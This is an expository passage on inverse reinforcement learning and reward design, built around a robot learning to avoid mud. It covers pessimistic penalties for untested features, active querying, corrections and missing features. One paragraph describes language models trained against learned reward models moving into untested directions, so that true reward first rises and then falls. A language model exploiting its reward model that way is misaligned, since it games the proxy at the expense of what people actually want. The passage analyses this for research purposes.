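An absent feature has a row of zeros in Σ, so only λ remains. With ν = 0, a behaviour consisting of k units of mud gets a penalty of β·k/√λ, which is 10βk when λ is 0.01. In the two-route example, three cells of mud get a penalty of 30β, while the tested difference between the asphalt and grass routes gets only 1.4β. In maximum entropy IRL, an avoided feature does not get the large penalty, because Σ includes routes that the person could have taken but did not. Inseparable features get the large penalty only when they occur apart. Of the penalties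 in this section, this one most closely follows the boundary between tested and untested directions.

The size of the penalty still comes from the designer. In the theory, β depends on λ, the amount of data n and an assumed limit B on the length of the true weight vector:

β = C·√((d + ln(1/δ))/(κ²n) + λB²)

where d is the number of features, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and C and κ are constants. Zhu and colleagues suggest a λ that makes the two terms under the root equal. The penalty for k units of mud is then √2·C·B·k, regardless of how many demonstrations there are. More data shrink the penalty on tested directions in proportion to 1/√n, but the penalty on mud stays tied to B, the designer's guess at how large a weight could be. For maximum entropy IRL, the theoretical β also grows with the number of possible trajectories, which would make it enormous on a real road map. In practice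 someone would have to choose a smaller β by hand.

The vector ν is a reference point, like the ones in the previous section. On the test map, with λ = 0.01 and ν = 0, the penalties are 25β for three cells of familiar grass and 30β for three cells of mud, so the penalty hardly separates them. With three cells of asphalt as the reference, the penalties become 8.5β for the grass and 34β for the mud. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as ν.

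Their main theorem states the coverage condition. With high probability, the loss compared with the best behaviour is at most a constant times

β·√((φ* − ν)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ* − ν))

where φ* is the feature count of the best behaviour. The data therefore have to cover good behaviour, but they need not cover all the bad alternatives. The result also holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so the robot does nearly as well as the best behaviour that the data cover. If the best route crosses firm, harmless mud, the bound is large and extra demonstrations without mud do not reduce it.

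A small example shows how the plain estimate fails. It has four options, three features and true weights of (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Option | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1, all with option 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 with option 1, one with option 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | One, with option 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | None |

Only one comparison, between options 2 and 3, gives information about the weight of feature 1. The person has a 27% chance of picking option 2, the worse one. If that happens, the estimated weight of feature 1 is positive, and the plain method chooses option 1 or 2 instead of option 4, losing at least 1 unit of reward. Its average loss therefore stays above 0.1 however large n becomes. The pessimistic method's loss shrinks towards zero because feature 2, the only feature of the best option, is well tested. Zhu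 and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons.

Feature 1 was compared once, so it is badly measured but not absent. The absent feature is feature 3, which no option contains. Zhu and colleagues make the weights identifiable by assuming that they sum to zero and that the weight vector has a length of at most 2. With many comparisons, the estimate for feature 3 is then about −1.5 if option 2 wins the single comparison and about +1.4 if it loses. Both values only balance the sum, since the data contain nothing about feature 3. The weight would matter if someone added a fifth option that contains feature 3.

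### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models use the same kind of estimate. They fit a reward model by maximum likelihood to people's choices between responses to a prompt, then use it to score any response. The features usually come from the inner layers of a pretrained language model. Zhu and colleagues point out that the features of meaningful text usually occupy a small part of the feature space, so the comparisons leave many directions almost untested. A language model trained for high scores can move in those directions. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues found that as training against a reward model went on, the true reward first rose and then fell. This fits the account, but it doesn't show whether the errors come from features that no comparison tested or from those that comparisons measured badly.

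The exact penalty is hard to compute when the reward is a large neural network. The training of InstructGPT, an early model trained on human comparisons, instead penalised moving away from the original language model, which Zhu and colleagues regard as a form of pessimism. But this penalty measures distance from the original model's usual output, not from the responses people compared, so a kind of response that the original model often writes but nobody ever compared gets no extra penalty. Averaging the scores of several reward models, or taking the lowest, would not necessarily help either. If the models share the same fixed features and differ only in a final linear layer, their scores need not differ along an untested direction, as with the linear cost maps for off-road driving. Zhu and colleagues' own experiments used small simulated problems, so they don't show how much explicit pessimism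 would improve a full-sized language model.

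## Obtaining the missing information

A pessimistic robot avoids mud without learning whether it is firm. To find out, it needs new evidence, such as a demonstration on muddy ground or an answer from a person who knows. Collecting that evidence takes people's time, and most methods work only if someone has already thought of mud.

### One detour around a muddy cell

The 25 drives in the yard gave weights of −0.41 for asphalt and −1.59 for grass, and left the mud weight at its initial value, say zero. Suppose the person now makes one drive in a second yard. The short route there has three cells of asphalt and one of mud, the detour has six cells of asphalt, and the person takes the detour. With the asphalt weight held at −0.41, the model's log-odds for the detour are

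3·(−0.41) − w(mud) = −1.23 − w(mud)

Mud is now an avoided feature. At a mud weight of zero, the model gives the muddy route a probability of 0.77. The demonstrated mud count is 0 and the expected count is 0.77, so the gradient is −0.77 and the weight falls.

The demonstrations support the negative sign, so it is not just a result of starting at zero. The routes in the first yard differ in length, which fixes the level of the rewards, and the person crossed three extra cells of asphalt to avoid one cell of mud. If all routes on both maps had the same length, the detour would show only that mud has a lower reward than asphalt.

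One drive is still weak evidence, because people make mistakes. With a Gaussian prior on the weight for mud (mean 0, standard deviation 1), a single detour raises the probability that the weight is negative from 0.50 to 0.76, and ten detours raise it above 0.999. The size of the penalty remains uncertain, as it does for any avoided feature.

### Several training environments

Training on both yards adds a new direction to D, the span of the differences between possible trajectories. Only differences between routes on the same map count, because the model compares routes that the driver could choose between. A map on which every route crosses exactly one muddy cell therefore gives no information about the reward for mud, even if the training data also includes a map without mud.

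The same idea works for rewards that engineers write by hand. An engineer normally adjusts one reward until it works in every training environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward w̃ᵢ for each environment Mᵢ and combined them by Bayes' rule:

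P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) · Π P(w̃ᵢ | w, Mᵢ)

Each factor in the product comes from inverse reward design, so a weight counts only if it could affect behaviour in the environment it was written for. Suppose an engineer writes mud weights of 0, 0 and −3 for three maps, and only the third map contains mud. A plain average gives −1 because it treats the two placeholder zeros the same as the deliberate −3. In the product, the first two factors do not depend on the mud weight.

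Ratner and colleagues asked 30 people to design rewards for five grid maps, none of which contained every terrain, and 60 people to design rewards for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51% less time on average than writing one reward for all of them, and led to 70% less regret in new environments. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best behaviour. In further tests, the advantage of separate rewards was clearest when each map had three or four of the five terrains. Designing rewards took longer on maps where few rewards would produce the right path, but it led to lower regret later, because those maps left less of the reward undetermined.

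The participants saw the desired path and had to find weights that produced it. The study therefore shows that people find it easier to express a preference one map at a time, but it doesn't show that they would remember to include a muddy map.

### Corrections after mistakes

Nobody can list every map in advance, so another approach is to correct the robot when it goes wrong. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a robot that faces a sequence of tasks and proposes a plan for each. If a plan falls short of the best one by more than ε, a person demonstrates the right behaviour.

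The robot knows at first only that each true weight lies between −1 and 1. It keeps a region that must contain the true weights w* and plans with the centre c of that region. Let x be the feature counts of its plan and x* those of the person's demonstration, both scaled so that their absolute values add up to at most 1. Under c, the robot's plan looked at least as good as the person's. Under w*, the person's is better by more than ε. Subtracting one statement from the other gives

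(w* − c)·(x* − x) > ε

The true weights therefore lie on a known side of a plane through the centre. The robot discards the other side and encloses what is left in the smallest possible ellipsoid. With d weights, each correction multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). The volume can't shrink for ever, because the region always keeps some space around w*, so the number of mistakes is at most

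2d(d+1)·ln(4√d/ε)

With ε = 0.1, that is about 100 mistakes for three weights and about 1,060 for ten. These are worst cases, in which an adversary picks the tasks. Amin and colleagues also prove that against such an adversary, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d·ln(1/ε) for every method.

If the robot wrongly plans a route through mud and the person goes round it, x* − x has a mud component, so the correction constrains the reward in a direction that all the earlier data left unconstrained. The bound limits the number of mistakes but not how bad each one is, so the robot could still sink in the first swamp it enters. In the basic version, the person can prevent this by judging the plan before the robot moves. In a version for single drives, the robot acts and the person takes over. Amin and colleagues argue that the person should then demonstrate from the exact state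 where the robot went wrong, since a new drive from the start might never come near it.

Wigness and colleagues made corrections of this kind with their two extra drives around danger zones, but their robot already had a feature for these zones, and the researchers knew where the zones were.

Learning is much faster if the robot can design the tasks. Amin and colleagues describe an artificial environment in which each state offers a choice between staying there for ever and moving to a reference state with a reward of zero. The robot adds a known bonus or penalty to each state and watches whether the person stays, which halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once. Seven such tasks determine all the rewards to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states. But someone has to build an environment that offers this choice for mud. If the environment is fixed and the robot can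 change only the bonuses, it can't learn the reward along any direction in which all behaviours have the same count, so no bonuses in the original yard would reveal anything about mud.

### Failures and imperfect drivers

Successful drives usually keep away from the worst places, while failed drives often end in them. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, use both. Their method gives each feature two weights and adds them to get the reward. The usual gradient trains the first weight on successful demonstrations. The second is

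w_F = (expected count − count in the failures) / λ

where the expected count comes from the robot's current behaviour, starting from the same places as the failed drives. If the failures averaged 2 cells of mud and the robot's current behaviour averages 0.5, the second weight for mud is −1.5/λ. The failures supply the sign, but λ, which the designer chooses, largely sets the size: −1.5 if λ is 1 and −15 if λ is 0.1. The second weight can work even if no successful drive started within reach of mud. In that case the first weight for mud keeps its random initial value, and all the information comes from the failures.

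A failed drive does not show which part of it was wrong, and it may share most of its route with a successful one. The first weight handles this by adjusting until the robot's counts match the successful drives. In a simulated test with an obstacle, ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL learned a reward that was flat around the obstacle, while Shiarlis and colleagues' method learned one that was properly low there.

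They also recorded 47 drives in which an expert steered a telepresence robot politely around people. For safety, they produced the 59 failures in a simulator, where they made the robot run into people, follow them or stand next to them. They then fitted one reward to each set and treated these as the true rewards when scoring the methods. Their method scored higher than ordinary IRL, but the comparison doesn't show how a robot would behave among people. Simulated failures are also limited to what the simulator includes, so a robot can get stuck in mud only if a programmer added mud.

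Many demonstrators perform imperfectly without failing outright. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires someone to state, for each driver, an upper limit ε on how much reward that driver loses compared with the best behaviour. The method keeps every reward function under which all the drivers stay within their limits. If a driver crosses gravel, this rules out rewards that make gravel terrible, and if a driver goes around it, this rules out rewards that make it wonderful.

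Kim and colleagues prove a condition under which a new driver is certain to narrow the set. They scale rewards to be nonnegative and to sum to 1 over all combinations of state and action. Let n be the number of combinations that earlier drivers used, and α the share of time that the new driver spends on others. The set shrinks if the new driver's limit is below α/n, because at least one reward is then ruled out. This reward is 1/n for each combination the earlier drivers used and 0 for every other. The earlier drivers are optimal under it, but the new driver loses α/n, which exceeds the limit.

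A competent driver in a new place can therefore show that unfamiliar gravel is harmless, which the pessimistic methods cannot learn. But a limit that is too low can exclude the true reward. The theory also covers only one environment. If that environment has no mud, no driver's loss depends on the reward for mud, so adding more drivers does not help determine that reward.

### Choosing what to ask

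A program can save people's time by choosing its questions. The usual criterion is expected information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights. If the question is a request for a demonstration on a particular map, the gain is

E[ln P(ξ | w) − ln P(ξ)]

The program draws weights w from its posterior and then draws a trajectory ξ that a driver with those weights might take. P(ξ) is the trajectory's probability averaged over the posterior. The gain is large when different plausible weights predict clearly different trajectories.

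The table gives this formula's values for mud, with the same Gaussian prior as before and the asphalt weight held at −0.41. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

| Map for the next demonstration | Expected information about the mud weight |
|---|---|
| The original yard | 0 |
| Every route crosses one muddy cell | 0 |
| Three cells of asphalt and one of mud, or six of asphalt | 0.11 bits |
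| Three cells of mud, or six of asphalt | 0.38 bits |

The last map is the most informative because three muddy cells triple the effect of the mud weight on the driver's choice.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this criterion with simulated experts on a 6 by 6 grid in which the rewards for mud, water and lava were unknown. The program chose where each demonstration should start, and it ended with less uncertainty and better behaviour than programs using random starts or other rules. One of those other rules was to start demonstrations wherever the expert's actions were hardest to predict. The grid had a "jail" cell that the expert could not leave, so every action there was equally good and the expert chose at random. The program using this rule requested every demonstration from the jail and learned nothing.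 Expected information gain avoids this problem because its formula cancels out any randomness that would remain even if the weights were known.

The test gave the program a lot of help. It supplied the type of every cell, and the program's prior put each unknown reward between −100 and 0, so the program never had to learn that mud was bad.

A longer paper by the same group, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), proposes a criterion that counts only information about whether the robot's current action in each state is correct, nearly correct or wrong. If the robot is at least nearly correct everywhere with high probability, its total loss stays below a chosen limit with at least that probability. This criterion wastes fewer questions when the robot will work in the environment where it learns. Once the robot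 has learned that the detour is better than crossing the mud, it no longer needs to ask how bad mud is. That would matter on another map where the only way round is much longer. When the goal is to learn the reward itself, the paper offers the ordinary criterion, which counts information about the reward.

Questions can also compare options that no sensible driver would choose. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) gives the example of Alice, whose software buys flights. She adjusts its reward until it picks a $7 nonstop flight in training, but forgets to penalise overnight flights, and the software later buys one. Her final reward showed only which training flight was best. The paper's method instead has her choose between two candidate rewards, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the $7 one, but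 her choice shows how she weighs sleep against money.

Such comparisons can show how large the penalty for an avoided feature is. If a person who always takes the road would rather cross one cell of grass than drive ten extra cells of asphalt, that preference puts an upper bound on the penalty for grass, in addition to the lower bound from their driving.

Mindermann and colleagues simulated the answers, using 20 features and a million candidate rewards. After as few as five questions, even small random sets of candidate rewards led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did. Choosing the sets by information gain improved the results substantially. But they note that their method cannot infer the weight of a feature absent from the training environment. If no flight in training had been overnight, an agent could have bought the same flight under both candidate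 rewards.

The remedy is to let the set of environments grow. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) started with most features at zero everywhere and released some in each new batch of maps. A simulated person answered two questions per batch, each separately for five maps. The program reached the best possible performance after about 40 answers, compared with at most 30 when all features were available from the start. This is the most direct test of the problem in this section, and new features added little to the number of answers. However, every feature was on the program's list from the beginning, and the simulated person had access to the true reward. While the weights were still uncertain, a cautious planner roughly halved the variance of the predicted reward, but it sometimes stayed near the start instead of heading for a goal.

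In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), an engineer writes a reward, a program proposes the driving scene that should be most informative about the true reward, and the engineer revises the reward to suit that scene. In a study with 14 robotics experts, this method led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than proposing random scenes or the most crowded ones. Some of the useful scenes looked easy. One was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

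The program can propose only scenes that its simulator can generate. He and Dragan say that their method works best when these scenes include everything the robot will meet after release, and that otherwise the robot may still fail in ways nobody anticipated.

### Supplying the knowledge directly

An engineer who already knows that mud is bad can set its cost by hand instead of demonstrating it. Wulfmeier and colleagues pretrained with a cost map made by applying a simple hand-written rule to laser scans, which required no labelled data. The rule marked a cell as an obstacle if the heights measured there differed by more than a threshold. It was safe but rejected many usable paths.

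Wulfmeier and colleagues tested how well each cost map separated drives that people had made from artificial drives that ended in collisions. The pretrained network accepted bad paths almost as rarely as the hand-written rule did, and it accepted far more good ones. Without pretraining, the network accepted bad paths more often. They were also considering a network that learns only the difference between the hand-written cost and the true one. In a linear version with weight decay pulling that difference towards zero, a feature absent from the demonstrations would keep exactly its hand-written cost.

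A person can convey similar knowledge more easily in a sentence, and Ratner and colleagues mention an earlier system that turns spoken-style commands into reward functions. "Mud is worse than grass" puts an upper limit on the mud weight. "Colour doesn't matter" does not affect the mud weight, but it can separate features that the demonstrations leave inseparable. In the earlier example with two sensors, a program that holds the weight for green at zero assigns the whole grass penalty to softness. Training from zero then gives softness a weight of −0.34, and the robot, previously indifferent, prefers three cells of firm green decking to three cells of sand by about 2.8 to 1.

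A language model could write such sentences without taking up anyone's time. But general knowledge that vehicles get stuck in mud is not evidence about a particular vehicle, and a vehicle with tracks might cross it easily.

### When the robot has no feature for mud

All the studies above gave the program a list of features or states that included what it had to learn about. If the list lacks the relevant feature, a correction can do harm. Suppose the robot in the yard has features only for asphalt and grass, so a muddy cell counts as empty and has a reward of zero. The person makes the detour described at the start of this section ten times. Based on these features, the person has chosen six cells of asphalt over three.

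Training on these ten drives together with the original 25 raises the asphalt weight from −0.41 to +0.54 and the grass weight from −1.59 to +0.54. Because the demonstrator avoided mud, the learned reward now favors longer routes and no longer penalizes grass. More demonstrations on the same map would make this worse.

Adding the feature later can correct the error. He and Dragan describe how to do this for written rewards. The program adds a weight, measures the new feature in all the earlier environments and recomputes the posterior from all the old evidence. In the yard, the ten detours would then count as evidence about mud, and the asphalt and grass weights would return to about −0.41 and −1.59. This works only if the old recordings show which cells were muddy.

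Someone first has to notice that a feature is missing. One clue is a poor fit. With the distorted weights, the model predicts that about 9 of the original 25 drives take a shortcut, but 14 did. With so few drives, that gap is easy to dismiss. The clue also appears only after people have driven around mud, so a robot facing its first muddy cell has to rely on its sensors. In the lava test without an indicator, the raw measurements were unusual enough to make a cautious robot turn away. But if a terrain classifier has no label for mud and reports asphalt, the program registers no uncertainty about the terrain, so choosing questions by expected information gain won't lead it to ask about the mud.
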